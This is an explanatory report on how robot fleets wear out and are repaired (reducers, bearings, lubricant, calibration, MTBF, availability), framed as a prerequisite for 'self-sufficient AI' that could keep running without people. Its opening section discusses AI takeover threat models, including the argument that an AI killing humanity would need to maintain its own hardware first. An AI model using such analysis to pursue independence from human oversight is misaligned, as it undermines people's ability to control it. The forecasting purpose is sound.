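# Can a robot fleet maintain itself? Robot upkeep as a stage on the way to AI that runs without humans

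## What is robot fleet upkeep, and why would AI without humans depend on it?

Fleet upkeep is all the work that keeps a population of robots usable: charging, inspection, calibration, lubrication, repair and replacement. People do most of it today. It matters to AI forecasting because some researchers want to know whether AI systems could keep running without people to maintain their machines. The usual answer is that robots would take over the technicians' work. But a robot that replaces failed servers will also break down as its battery ages, its gears wear and its joints drift out of adjustment. Another robot could repair it, and that robot will eventually need repair too.

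### Self-sufficient AI

The term "self-sufficient AI" comes from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a January post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, presents it as a more concrete milestone than "artificial general intelligence". An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every person died at once. Cotra counts the physical infrastructure as part of that population: the chips the AI runs on, the industry that makes and powers them, and "robots that can build and maintain that stack".

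Making copies requires mines, chip factories and new power plants. Before any of that, Cotra writes, the AIs would have to keep repairing and eventually replacing the hardware that sustains them, "just to avoid powering down". She pictures swarms of robots working on the power supply and on the buildings that house the chips. Even an AI population that had given up on growth would need those robots in working order.

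Her definition depends on what people have deployed by then, as well as on what AI could do in principle. If humans still built and maintained the power plants on the day they died, she notes, capable AIs might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough to keep the grid running. The same problem applies to the workshops that repair the robots. A fleet that relies on its makers and their technicians for every repair starts to shrink once those people are gone, however good its software is.

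This dependence bears on arguments about AI takeover. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. Writing in Scientific American, a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, lists the ability to keep running without human support among four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee give estimates decades apart for when AI might have that ability.

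Some hardware can run for years without upkeep. Microsoft sank a sealed data center, Project Natick, and left it for two years. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that fewer than one in a hundred servers failed, about an eighth of the rate at equivalent sites on land. Microsoft attributed this to the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of staff who bump into machines and pull out cables. Nobody could reach the servers that did fail, so they stayed out of service and their work moved to healthy ones. According to the paper, such losses would be expected to compound over longer stays. AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years. An AI population with spare capacity could therefore put off repairs inside its server halls for a while. But turbines and robots have many more moving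 parts than servers, so Natick's results may not apply to them.

### Three stages of infrastructure, and the robots inside each

Accounts of what AI would need to run by itself often list three things: data centers maintained by robots, and power and chip supplies that run without people. People often describe these as stages, as if AI would reach them one after another. Robot upkeep is part of all three, but these accounts tend not to discuss it separately.

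A Microsoft paper, *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), describes the data-center stage. It reports that physical repairs, mostly done by hand, usually take days, and that robots might cut this to minutes. The team built prototypes only for the care of optical transceivers (the plugs that turn electrical signals into light and back). One robot pulls a transceiver out and pushes it back in, which fixes a surprising number of faults. Another cleans the transceiver and the end of its fiber, and requests human help when it cannot confirm that the parts are clean. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, from September 2026, describes similar trials at Meta, with two-armed robots that handle cables under human supervision.

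Hong and colleagues grade such automation from Level 0, where technicians do everything, to Level 4, where every data-center repair happens without human supervision. Level 4 covers repairs to the data center, not to the robots, so a site could reach it while human mechanics still maintained the robots. Hong and colleagues observe that small modular robots with common parts are easier to repair than a single large one. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether people or robots would do the repairs.

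Power plants have heavier machinery. Fortune (2026) reported in August that cranks had broken off small gas engines that power data centers, and that turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and at smaller sites in Britain. The reports about the engines and Colossus rest on unnamed sources, and these incidents don't establish a failure rate. But they give a fair picture of the work a robot crew would take over, which includes handling big, hot, heavy parts and finding damage before it spreads.

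Chips have the longest supply chain. AI Impacts points out that each step has only a few key players, scattered around the world, and that engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. In the Asterisk interview, Lee admits that he doesn't know the industry well, but guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks and still need people because machines sometimes need fixing. If robots take over the repairs, every factory in the chain will have to maintain those robots too.

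In the interview, Cotra lists the maintenance and manufacturing of robots among the jobs for AI, along with mining and power construction. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, though, she expects that once AI research has automated itself, automating the production of AI will mainly require rolling out AI to enough places and making enough actuators (units that move something, such as a robot's joint) for it to operate. This accounts for manufacturing robots but not for how long they last. If they last only a few months, factories will have to keep making replacements to maintain the number needed.

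*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) divides the problem more finely, with a list of 21 technologies that has separate entries for self-repair, self-diagnosis, replacing worn-out hardware and providing spare parts. It treats energy supply separately from all of these. The list was developed through conversations with ChatGPT, and language models also rated how hard each item would be, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of difficulty. Even this list has no separate entry for the small robots that carry out repairs, which it treats as a means of self-repair.

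Fleet upkeep therefore matters at all three stages. The same robots, or robots with the same gearboxes and batteries, could work in the server hall, the power plant and the chip factory, so a shortage of working robots would hurt all three at once. In turn, robots need electricity to charge and chips for their controllers, and the models that steer them may run in the data center they maintain. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* instead defines its stages by who does the physical work, starting with human labourers directed by AI and later moving to fully autonomous robot factories. Under that scheme, machines could take over robot repair from people at any point.

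### What a robot consists of, and how engineers measure its failures

A robot arm or leg is a chain of rigid pieces connected by powered joints. Each joint has an actuator, which usually contains an electric motor and a reducer. The motor spins fast but with little turning force, and the reducer, a precision gearbox, converts that spin into slow, strong movement. Bearings carry the load and let the shafts turn freely. An encoder measures the joint's position for the controller, the computer that commands the motors. An arm ends in a gripper or a hand, often with its own small actuators, and a mobile robot also carries a battery, cameras, and wheels or legs. Calibration restores the match between the positions in the controller's records and the parts' actual positions.

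Mean time between failures (MTBF) is a population's total operating hours divided by its number of failures. If 1,000 new actuators run for 285 hours each and ten of them fail, the total is 285,000 hours and the MTBF is 28,500 hours, more than three years of continuous work. But no actuator in this test ran for more than twelve days, so the MTBF measures only how often new parts fail. It can't be used to predict their wear-out life, which is the operating time after which the failure rate climbs because the parts are worn. The actuators might start to wear out after 10,000 hours, and the test would not have shown it.

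A whole robot fails more often than any one of its parts. If it has thirty of these actuators and stops when any one fails, the failure rates add up, and the robot's MTBF is a thirtieth of a single actuator's: 950 hours, or about forty days of continuous work.

What the owner of a fleet cares about is availability, the share of the time a machine is wanted in which it works. It depends on repair time as much as on failures:

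availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean repair time)

Repair time runs from the breakdown to the return to service, so it includes diagnosis and waiting for parts. If the robot above takes 50 hours to repair on average, its availability is 950 ÷ 1,000, or 0.95. If the average repair took five hours instead, availability would rise to about 0.995 with the same actuators.

The formula assumes that somebody repairs the robots. Without repair, availability keeps falling and never settles at a steady level. At a constant failure rate, about one in 10,000 of these robots would still be running after a year of continuous work.

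A group of robots can be much more reliable than any one of its members. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, works this out for uncrewed data centers in space, which no technician can visit. If a job needs any two of four robots, and each robot is available 95% of the time, at least two will be working 99.95% of the time. That leaves a gap of under five hours a year, compared with about 440 hours for a single robot with the same availability. Robots that can repair one another also don't need a higher rank of machine to repair them, provided that enough of them are working at any moment. The calculation assumes that the robots fail independently. A bad software update or a faulty batch of bearings could stop all four at once, leaving none to start repairs.

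Turyshev plans for this by including a spare robot and giving his servicing robots joints that another robot can swap. The workload alone would hardly require these measures. He estimates that each megawatt of computing needs 560 to 700 productive robot-hours a year, less than a tenth of the hours in a year, so on paper one robot could do all that work. These estimates come from a model of a facility that nobody has built, and he assumes that replacement parts arrive from Earth.

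### Five levels of upkeep

"The robots can maintain themselves" could mean that they find their own charging docks, or that they cast and grind their own gears. The ladder below, which is this report's own and not an industry standard, separates such claims.

1. Charging and inspection. The robot recharges or changes its battery charge at a dock, and sensors check it for damage.
2. Calibration and lubrication. The robot gets back its accuracy and its grease and keeps all its parts.
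3. Module swap. A whole unit, such as a battery, a hand or a limb, comes off and another goes on. Nobody opens the unit.
4. Bench repair. A person or a robot opens the unit and replaces a part inside it, such as a bearing or a gear.
5. Making the parts. Factories turn raw materials into new bearings, gears, motors, battery cells and electronics.

Even the first level of upkeep takes up part of the working day. According to TechRadar, data-center staff at Meta complain that autonomous robots spend far too long charging.

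Level 3 depends heavily on design. Universe Today's *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* describes Turyshev's orbital data center, where an automatic changer can swap the 5-kilowatt modules that hold the computing hardware, and robotic arms with six or seven joints handle pumps, batteries and power converters. The robot needs no skill with chips, because the designers have put all the delicate work inside the module. But it must follow the right procedure, because a module that loses its cooling while running heats up by nearly half a degree Celsius a second and overheats in under a minute.

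Swapping parts also reduces the downtime a weak part causes. In the Asterisk interview, Lee gives the example of a robot that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn down. If the trip takes another week, the robot is available half the time. If a second robot can fit a new elbow within an hour, availability is above 99 percent. But the motor still wears out after a week, so the fleet uses one elbow per robot per week. How long it can keep doing so depends on levels 4 and 5, bench repair and parts manufacture. Repair can restore worn elbows while spare motors and bearings last, but only manufacture can replace those spares.

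Repair coverage is the share of failures that robots can fix without a person. Every breakdown counts, so common faults affect the figure more than rare ones. Small gaps in coverage matter a great deal when no person will ever be there to make the repair. With 90 percent coverage, the robot that fails every 950 hours on average will work for an average of 9,500 hours, or about thirteen months of continuous work, before it has a failure that other robots cannot fix. With 99 percent coverage, that average rises to almost eleven years, if the robot's other parts do not wear out first.

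Turyshev sets a comparable requirement for work on the data center itself. No more than about one operation in a thousand should still need outside help after the robots have retried, changed tools or called in another robot. At roughly 400 operations per megawatt each year, that means one call for help every two or three years for each megawatt. A gigawatt site, a thousand times larger, would make about 400 calls a year at the same rate, so he aims for closer to one in ten thousand at large scale.

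A coverage figure means little without the level of upkeep and the period it refers to. Robots that can swap every module on one another have coverage close to 100 percent while they have spare modules. Once the spares run out, the same robots can fix only faults that need no new part.

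## What wears out in a robot, and how is it put right?

Some robot faults need only fresh grease or a corrected zero position, and others need a new part. The table lists the usual first sign of trouble in each main part, the repair, and the level of upkeep. The level depends partly on design. A motor bolted to the outside of a factory arm comes off as a module, but the same motor inside a sealed actuator needs bench repair, unless the fleet replaces the whole actuator.

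| Part | Usual first sign | Repair | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducer | Iron in the grease, vibration, growing play in the joint | Fit a new gear set or reducer, then recalibrate | 4 |
| Bearing | Noise, heat, metal particles in the oil | Press out the old bearing and fit a new one | 4 |
| Motor | More current or heat for the same movement | Replace the motor, then recalibrate | 3 or 4 |
| Brake | The joint sags when the power goes off | Replace the brake, often together with the motor | 3 or 4 |
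| Cables and connectors | Faults that come and go as the arm moves | Clean the contacts or replace the cable | 3 or 4 |
| Encoder | Missed counts or sudden jumps in position | Replace the encoder, then recalibrate | 3 or 4 |
| Encoder backup battery | Low-battery alert | Replace it before it runs out | 3 |
| Lubricant | Dark color, rising iron content, leaks | Drain and refill | 2 |
| Drive battery | Less working time per charge | Swap the pack | 3 |
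| Hand | Slack fingers, dropped objects | Swap the finger or the hand | 3 |
| Touch sensor | A reading above zero when the hand is empty | Reset the zero; later, replace the fingertip | 2 or 3 |

### Bearings and the loads they carry

Inside a bearing, balls or rollers run between two steel rings, and each one squeezes the steel slightly as it passes. After millions of passes, tiny cracks form below the surface, and flakes of metal break away and damage other surfaces. This fatigue eventually happens even in a clean, well-greased bearing, but dirt, shocks and poor lubrication bring it on sooner.

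Identical bearings fail at very different ages, so makers quote an L10 life, the number of revolutions that 90 percent of them will reach. The standard formula for ball bearings is:

L10 = (C ÷ P)³ million revolutions

A ball bearing's L10 life, the life that 90 percent of such bearings reach, is (C/P)³ million revolutions. P is the load on the bearing, and C is its rated load, at which the L10 life is one million revolutions. A bearing rated at 10 kilonewtons that carries 1 kilonewton has an L10 life of 1,000 million revolutions, or about 16,700 hours at 1,000 revolutions per minute. Adding 20 percent to the load cuts that life by 42 percent, to about 579 million revolutions. For roller bearings the exponent is 10/3 instead of 3, and the same extra load shortens their life by about 46 percent.

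By the same formula, if a robot moves more gently and the load on a ball bearing falls by a fifth, the bearing's L10 life nearly doubles. A fleet short of spares could therefore make its parts last longer by working more slowly or lifting less.

### Reducers

Many compact robot joints use a strain-wave gear. The motor turns an oval hub with a thin ball bearing around it. The hub pushes a flexible steel cup outwards at two opposite points, where teeth on the cup mesh with teeth on a rigid outer ring. The ring has two more teeth than the cup, so each full turn of the hub rotates the cup by two teeth in the opposite direction. If the cup has 200 teeth, the motor turns 100 times for every turn of the joint.

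The cup bends twice with every turn of the motor, but its maker designs it to survive this indefinitely at normal loads. The bearing around the hub sets the gear's life. A catalogue, Harmonic Drive's *Speed Reducers for Precision Motion Control*, gives this formula:

life in hours = rated life × (rated torque ÷ average torque)³ × (rated speed ÷ average speed)

The company's standard gears have a rated L10 life of 7,000 hours, and its stronger gears have one of 10,000 hours. The formula includes speed because a faster bearing completes the same number of revolutions in fewer hours.

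Harmonic Drive works through an example for a joint with a 120:1 gear. The joint turns at up to 14 revolutions per minute against a steady torque of 320 newton-metres, with short bursts of 400 as it starts. The average torque comes to 319 newton-metres, slightly above the rated 294. The motor side averages 1,440 revolutions per minute, below the rated 2,000. The result is:

7,000 × (294 ÷ 319)³ × (2,000 ÷ 1,440) ≈ 7,610 hours

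That is about ten and a half months of continuous work. By then, a tenth of such gears will have worn out. The company puts average life at five times that long, so half should last more than 38,000 hours, or over four years.

This spread makes it hard to know when to replace a gear. If a fleet replaced every gear at its L10 life, about nine in ten of those it discarded would still work. But if it waited, some joints would fail before their gears were replaced. In a robot with thirty equally loaded joints, the chance that all thirty gears reach their L10 life is 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent. The fleet would do better to watch each joint for signs of wear.

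Heavier factory arms often use RV reducers, in which small crankshafts swing a pair of gears around a ring of pins. Nabtesco's *Precision Reduction Gear RV* gives a rated life of 6,000 hours at rated torque and speed. Its life formula is like Harmonic Drive's, but with the exponent for roller bearings, 10/3. In one example, a reducer turning a loaded table at about two-thirds of its rated torque has a calculated life of 29,981 hours. Nabtesco converts this into almost 55 years because the table moves for only an hour and a half a day. If the same reducer ran around the clock under the same load, it would reach the end of its calculated life in under three and a half years.

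Shocks can also damage a strain-wave gear. At eight to nine times the rated torque, the teeth of a moving gear can jump out of place, which Harmonic Drive calls ratcheting. The gear's flexible cup may then sit off-center, vibrate and crack, and the worn teeth may jump more easily next time. At 16 to 17 times the rated torque, the cup can buckle.

Smaller shocks add up. In Harmonic Drive's example, the gear can take 1,190 emergency stops of 500 newton-metres, each lasting 0.15 seconds, before the cup risks fatigue. At one stop a day, it would reach that limit in a little over three years. Small movements can also shorten a reducer's life. Nabtesco warns that when a joint moves back and forth through ten degrees or less, the lubricant may not spread properly and the load falls on the same few spots.

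### Motors, brakes, cables and encoders

Most modern robot motors have no brushes, so they have no sliding electrical contacts to wear away. Their bearings still wear, and heat ages the insulation on their copper windings. A common rule of thumb is that every extra 10°C halves the insulation's life. A motor that draws more current than usual may be working harder because a gear has begun to bind, in which case a new motor would soon run just as hot.

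The brake keeps the joint from dropping when the power is off. Springs press a friction disc into place, and an electromagnet pulls it free when the robot moves. The disc wears little when it holds a joint in place, but emergency stops grind it down, and oil from a leaking seal can make it slip. A robot can test the brake by closing it and pushing against it with the motor at a known torque. If the joint moves, the brake no longer holds.

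Cables fail because they bend. Copper strands break one by one, insulation rubs through, and vibration loosens connectors or wears their contacts. A half-broken wire may conduct in one pose and not in another, so a mechanic has to move the arm slowly while watching the signal. Routing cables through the middle of the joints protects them, and Nabtesco sells hollow reducers for this purpose. But this routing makes replacement harder, because the mechanic must thread a soft, springy cable through each joint and leave enough slack for it to turn.

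An encoder measures the angle of a motor shaft by reading a patterned disc or a magnet on the shaft. Oil, dust or condensation can blur the signal from an optical disc, and a hard knock can shift the disc on its shaft. The encoder measures the angle only within one turn, so many arms also count full turns, and a small backup battery preserves this count while the main power is off.

If the battery runs out during a power cut, the robot loses the count and with it the joint's position, although no other part has failed. ABB, a large maker of industrial robots, instructs owners of its IRB 6710 to replace the battery at a set interval or when the low-battery alert appears (*Maintenance*, 2023). In a presentation on another arm, the IRB 6700, ABB (2014) gives an interval of four years in three-shift work, whereas the alert on the previous model came after two years.

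### Lubricant, drive batteries and hands

Grease and oil break down with heat and constant shearing between moving surfaces, and they collect metal from the parts they protect. ABB's *Data-based robot maintenance* explains that bearings shed metal into the gear oil, and that owners must change the oil after 20,000 to 24,000 hours to avoid permanent damage. The oil is far cheaper than the gears, which ABB describes as the most expensive mechanical parts of a robot.

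Other designs need much more frequent lubricant changes. Harmonic Drive recommends changing the oil in oil-lubricated strain-wave gears after the first 100 hours, then every 1,000 hours or six months. A joint in continuous use would need eight or nine changes a year. For grease-lubricated gears, the interval depends on temperature and the number of motor turns. Above the rated torque, it shrinks with the cube of the load, as bearing life does. The company gives its greases a storage life of five years in sealed containers, so a fleet could not count on a stockpile staying usable for decades.

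Mobile robots also wear out their drive batteries. Lithium-ion cells lose capacity with every charge and discharge, and even when unused. Heat and long periods at full charge speed this up. Makers usually state cycle life as the number of full cycles before capacity falls to a set share of the original, often 80 percent. If a pack lasts 1,000 full cycles, a robot that drains it four times a day would reach that point in 250 days. The pack would still work, but the robot would have to stop more often to recharge or swap it. Rebuilding the pack with new cells is a level 4 job that involves cutting and welding live electrical connections.

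A robot's hands have many small, lightly built parts that regularly hit things. The cords that pull the fingers stretch and fray, tiny gears lose teeth, and soft fingertips tear. A touch sensor under a rubber skin drifts as the rubber hardens or wears thin, so the same grip gives a different reading. The robot can correct a small drift by resetting the sensor while the hand is empty and then pressing it against a scale or a spring of known stiffness, but it cannot restore sensitivity that the skin has lost. A robot with a failing hand may also be unable to do the delicate work of repairing another hand, so it would make sense to swap hands early and keep some good ones in reserve.

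### How a joint gets its zero position back

The controller calculates a joint's angle from the motor's position and a stored number, the offset:

joint angle = (motor position − offset) ÷ gear ratio

The offset is the motor position at which the joint is at zero. It depends on the particular encoder, the angle at which the encoder is mounted on the motor, and the tooth at which the motor's gear engages. A new motor has its encoder at a different angle, and its gear may engage at a different tooth, so the joint needs recalibration even if the new motor is perfect. The joint also needs recalibration after an encoder or reducer is replaced, and can need it after a collision if a coupling slips.

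For a single joint, recalibration goes like this:

1. Move the joint slowly to a reference position that does not depend on the encoder, such as a pair of marks, a pin that fits into a hole, or a fixed stop.
2. Read the motor position there.
3. Store the new offset and reset the count of turns.
4. Move the joint away and bring it back from the same side, so that play in the gears does not change the result.
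5. Check that the hand reaches a known point in several different poses.

If a dead battery has wiped only the count of motor turns, the job is easier. In a joint with a 120:1 reducer, one motor turn moves the joint by three degrees. Someone only has to bring the joint to within 1.5 degrees of its marks, and the encoder supplies the exact angle. But if the count is wrong by one turn, the joint is three degrees off, and a hand one metre away misses its target by about five centimetres.

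Much smaller errors also matter, because they add up along the arm. An error in a joint's angle moves the fingertips by that angle, in radians, times their distance from the joint. Suppose the shoulder, elbow and wrist are 1,000, 600 and 200 millimetres from the fingertips, and each joint is wrong by a tenth of a degree. If all three errors point the same way, the fingertips are off by about 3 millimetres (1.7 + 1.0 + 0.3). In another pose the errors may partly cancel. An arm can therefore pass a test at one point and miss a connector half a metre from that point.

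A robot can correct all its joints together using a camera. It holds a patterned board in front of the camera and moves it through a few dozen poses. Software compares where the board appears in each picture with where it should appear according to the joint angles, then finds the joint offsets that minimize the total mismatch. Reference contacts work similarly. The arm gently touches a ball or peg from several sides and records its joint angles at each touch. Neither method uses up any parts, so one robot could hold the board or the camera for another.

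Both methods need a reliable reference to measure against. If nobody knows exactly where the camera is, the software can't distinguish an error in the first joint from a robot that stands slightly turned on its base. A few targets bolted to the floor would let the software tell the two apart, provided the targets don't move.

Calibration can't remove backlash, the play between gear teeth. Nabtesco specifies backlash of about one sixtieth of a degree for most of its new reducers, which lets a hand one metre from the joint move by 0.3 millimetres. Wear increases this play. The joint can come to rest anywhere within it, so no single calibration offset is right every time.

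### Service schedules for factory arms

Chris Williams manages support services at Yaskawa Motoman, another robot maker. Williams (2026), in *Steps for Proactive Robot Reliability and Safety*, puts the typical interval between maintenance visits at 6,000 servo hours, which the robot counts. An arm that never stopped would need a visit every 250 days. He also gives average replacement intervals of one year for the controller's air filter, two years for gear oil, and three years for gaskets and for the controller's battery and fan. Owners replace seals, cables and connectors as needed.

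Other manufacturers schedule the work differently. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* includes a visual check every 150 hours or every week, especially of grippers and other parts that might hit something. Every 1,000 hours or three months, someone must also check the bolts and look for dirt around the gearbox seals. For the IRB 6700, ABB lists a 20-minute annual inspection and an oil change every 20,000 hours. The gears need an inspection or overhaul after eight years of three-shift work in normal car-body production. In the *Maintenance* chapter of its IRB 8700 manual, ABB says an overhaul may be necessary at 40,000 hours, depending on the work and the surroundings.

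These overhaul intervals look long compared with rated reducer lives of 6,000 to 10,000 hours. Much of the difference comes from load. At half its rated torque, a Nabtesco reducer's calculated life rises tenfold, to about 60,000 hours. Arms also pause between movements, and most gears outlast their L10 life. The intervals are still the makers' advice for expected conditions, not measurements of how long the parts last. Nabtesco, for example, specifies a well-ventilated place with little dust and a temperature between −10 and 40°C. Robots that work outdoors at a power plant or a mine might need service much sooner.

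A fixed schedule also treats hard-worked and idle robots alike. ABB sells a service that records torque, acceleration and idle time for each joint, and says this analysis usually finds that fewer than five percent of robots urgently need attention. An independent check of that figure would be useful because ABB has a commercial interest in it, but the reasoning fits the bearing formula, which implies that two identical arms with different loads should wear at very different rates.

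Kanitani, an engineer at the Japanese robot maker Nachi-Fujikoshi, had already described a version of this method in 2008 in *Reliability of large sized FPD panel handling robot*, for arms that carry sheets of glass several metres across. The controller records the average torque while the robot runs its program, then uses the bearing-life formula to calculate and display an overhaul interval. If the interval is too short, the controller alerts the owner to change the program. Once production starts, a remote computer monitors torque and the time each work cycle takes, since a change in either can be a sign of wear.

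AI could take over this monitoring without robot hands, and it could change a robot's movements before a part fails. It would also have to find out why parts fail. ABB gives the example of a badly written program that overloads a joint. If a mechanic replaces the worn part without fixing the program, the new part will wear out the same way.

### Replacing a reducer, from diagnosis to test run

Suppose a grease sample from the elbow of a factory arm contains far more iron than the last one. Williams says such a spike can mean a damaged drive, and describes three further checks. A technician can jog the joint, moving it slowly by hand control, to find vibration or gear noise. A recording of motor torque shows whether the motion is uneven. To measure backlash, the technician puts the robot in a specified position and places a dial indicator, a gauge with a fine spring-loaded tip, against the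 arm. Robot makers usually do the torque and backlash tests themselves. If all the results indicate a fault in the elbow, its reducer has to be removed.

The procedure varies by model, but the main steps are similar. The mechanic moves the arm to a pose with little weight on the elbow, supports it with a hoist or stand, and locks off the power. The brake is often inside the motor, so once the motor is off, the support may be all that holds the joint. The mechanic then drains the oil, unplugs the cables, undoes the motor bolts with a hex key and draws the motor straight out, taking care not to chip the small gear on its shaft. Next the mechanic lifts away the outer part of the arm with the hoist and unbolts the reducer. Reducers in Nabtesco's E series weigh 2.5 to 66 kilograms, so the larger ones need a hoist too.

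Before fitting the new gear, the mechanic removes old sealant, degreases the mating surfaces and feels for burrs around the bolt holes, because even a burr too small to see easily can tilt the gear. For its strain-wave gears, Harmonic Drive sets alignment tolerances of roughly 0.01 to 0.07 millimetres, depending on the gear's size and the surface. It also matches the three main pieces of each gear at the factory and gives them serial numbers, so a workshop repairing several joints at once must keep each set together.

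Fitting those three pieces together is the most delicate step. The mechanic has to join the thin steel cup and the outer ring without knocking their teeth, then slide in the oval hub. Harmonic Drive recommends turning the hub's bearing while inserting the hub, because pushing hard along the shaft can cause damage. If the teeth engage unevenly, the cup sits off-center, and the mechanic may notice only that the hub turns less smoothly than it should. A camera can't see the teeth once the hub is in, so a robot doing this job would need to sense small changes in force and stop before pushing too hard.

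The mechanic tightens the bolts with a torque wrench in a crisscross pattern, first to about half the specified torque and then to the full value. On one of Harmonic Drive's smallest gears, full torque is only 2 newton-metres, and too much force could strip a thread or distort the ring. The mechanic also has to seat rubber O-rings without pinching them, apply thread-locking glue, and add the right amount of grease in the right places.

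A fleet can avoid some of this by stocking complete gear units. Harmonic Drive also sells its gears preassembled in a housing, and greases many of them before shipping. The robot still has to lift the arm, clean the surfaces, align the unit and tighten the bolts, but it doesn't have to handle the bare cup. But each replacement discards a housing and an output bearing that might have had years of life left, unless someone later opens the old unit and reuses them.

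Once the new reducer is in place, the mechanic refits the outer arm and the motor. The motor's gear has to mesh with the reducer's teeth, which may take a slight turn back and forth. The mechanic then refits the cables, adds oil and recalibrates the robot, since the old offset no longer applies. ABB treats this as skilled work. Its training center in Shanghai scheduled a five-day course for September 2026, *IRB 6700 Mechanical Maintenance*, that covers gearbox, motor and cable replacement and fine calibration.

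The last step is a test run, which ABB's *Product manual* (2023) covers in a separate section. A sensible run starts slowly and without a load, while the mechanic looks for leaks and listens for rubbing. The arm then repeats its normal movements at full speed, and the mechanic compares motor torque and temperature with records from before the fault. The mechanic also measures backlash again to see whether the play is gone. If the new gear is a strain-wave gear that runs in oil, the first oil change is due 100 hours later.

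## How reliable are factory robots?

According to Sickler's *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019), makers of factory arms often claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. In *Sustainably cost-efficient* (2021), the German maker KUKA claimed 400,000 hours for an arm that stacks goods on pallets. Users' records give much lower figures, but many of the records are old, and users often count failures that a maker would blame on something else.

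### What an MTBF of 100,000 hours means

A robot rated at 100,000 hours might run that long without failing, but the rating doesn't predict that it will. At 8,760 hours a year, 100,000 hours is 11.4 years, and Formic, a company that supplies factories with robots for an hourly fee, concludes that a robot with this rating could work for more than 11 years without failing. Sickler mocks a similar promise of 43 years, which seems to come from dividing 100,000 hours by about 2,300 working hours a year, or roughly one shift.

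Mean time between failures (MTBF) is an average across many robots. A fleet of 1,000 arms running all year logs 8.76 million hours. It would have about 88 failures in that year at an MTBF of 100,000 hours, and about 219 at 40,000 hours. Even if the failure rate never rose, only 37 percent of arms with a 100,000-hour MTBF would run continuously for 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years, without a failure.

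In practice the failure rate rises because parts wear out. *The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* (2020) puts the life of a typical arm at 10 to 15 years, after which worn gears, drives and bearings make it inaccurate and it needs refurbishing. The review also cites a Canadian survey from 2000 in which robots averaged less than 5,000 production hours a year. At 5,000 hours a year, an arm would run for 75,000 hours in 15 years, so most arms are retired or refurbished before they have run for as long as the higher claimed MTBFs.

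To get a figure like 400,000 hours, a maker must add up the hours of many younger arms or calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, because waiting for typical arms to fail would take decades. KUKA gives no sample size, test period or definition of failure. It says the arm needs an oil change every 20,000 hours, so an arm would need about twenty if it ran for 400,000 hours.

### Early, random and wear-out failures

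Engineers often draw a machine's failure rate over its life as a "bathtub curve". The rate starts high, because some machines leave the factory with bad parts or assembly mistakes. It then falls and stays low for a long time, with failures at random ages, before rising as parts wear out. Bearings generally follow this pattern, according to *Knowledge Informed Machine Learning using a Weibull-based Loss Function* (2022).

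To find out which part of the curve a population is on, engineers fit a Weibull distribution to the ages at which its members failed:

share failed by age t = 1 − exp(−(t ÷ η)^β)

The scale parameter, η, is the age by which 63 percent of parts have failed. The shape parameter, β, describes how the failure rate changes with age. If β is below 1, the rate falls, which is typical of early failures. If β is 1, the rate stays constant, so an old part is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. If β is above 1, the rate rises, as it does with wear. Each doubling of age multiplies the rate by 2^(β − 1).

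Real machines can differ widely on this scale. *A Data-Assisted Reliability Model for Carrier-Assisted Cold Data Storage Systems* (2019) covers the robots that fetch tape cartridges in large data libraries. Their shape parameter was 0.76, so the failure rate fell by about 15 percent with each doubling of use, and they averaged about 580,000 cartridge exchanges before a critical failure. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016) gives a shape parameter of 6.1 for a set of components in a particle accelerator. Their fitted MTBF was 494 weeks, but failures only began to appear after about 200 weeks, so engineers who stopped counting after three years would have seen none.

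The table applies these shapes to three imaginary populations that all have a mean life of 100,000 hours.

| Shape (β) | Failure rate | Failed by 10,000 hours | Failed by 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Falls with age | 18% | 68% |
| 1 | Constant | 10% | 63% |
| 6.1 | Rises steeply | Almost none | 47% |

The right maintenance depends on how the failure rate changes with age. If the rate falls, the owner should test new machines hard before they start work, and replacing a part that has survived for a while makes failure more likely. If the rate is constant, replacing working parts doesn't prevent failures, so the owner should keep spares and replace parts only when they fail. Planned replacement helps only if the rate rises.

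A standard from ANSI (1992), the American standards body, sets out a test to catch early failures in new and rebuilt robots before they go into service. A fleet that repairs itself would need time and equipment to test its own work, because every rebuild can introduce a bad part or an assembly mistake.

### Records from users

In 1974, Joseph Engelberger, whose company built the first industrial robots, the Unimates, summarized three million hours of their work. According to the 2020 review, the Unimates ran for an average of 500 hours between failures, or about three weeks of continuous work, and took an average of eight hours to repair. Because people kept repairing them, they were available about 98 percent of the time over ten years. The review puts the next generation at about 8,000 hours between failures and attributes the improvement to testing before delivery.

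The best-known field study comes from Toyota. Sakai and Amasaka (2007), in *The robot reliability design and improvement method*, used Weibull analysis of robot defects to choose countermeasures: screening components, improving the design and estimating how long parts would last. Screening removes the early failures in the bathtub curve, and lifetime estimates help staff replace parts before they reach the wear-out phase. According to the 2020 review, the sample was 300 robots on a car assembly line, and their MTBF rose to about 30,000 hours. The review doesn't give the observation period or the shape parameters, so it is hard to tell whether the robots were old enough for wear to have affected that figure.

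Thirty thousand hours is still a good result, and it comes from a company known for careful maintenance. Other users did worse. In the Canadian survey, the most common MTBF was 500 to 1,000 hours, and most companies needed one to four hours for a repair. But these users named software failures, human error and circuit-board trouble as the main causes, so their figures cover much more than worn gears. Only a little over half the companies kept reliability and safety records. A British study of about 200 mature robots in car production, with data from 1999, ranked the main types of failure, but its records weren't detailed enough to estimate the failure rate well.

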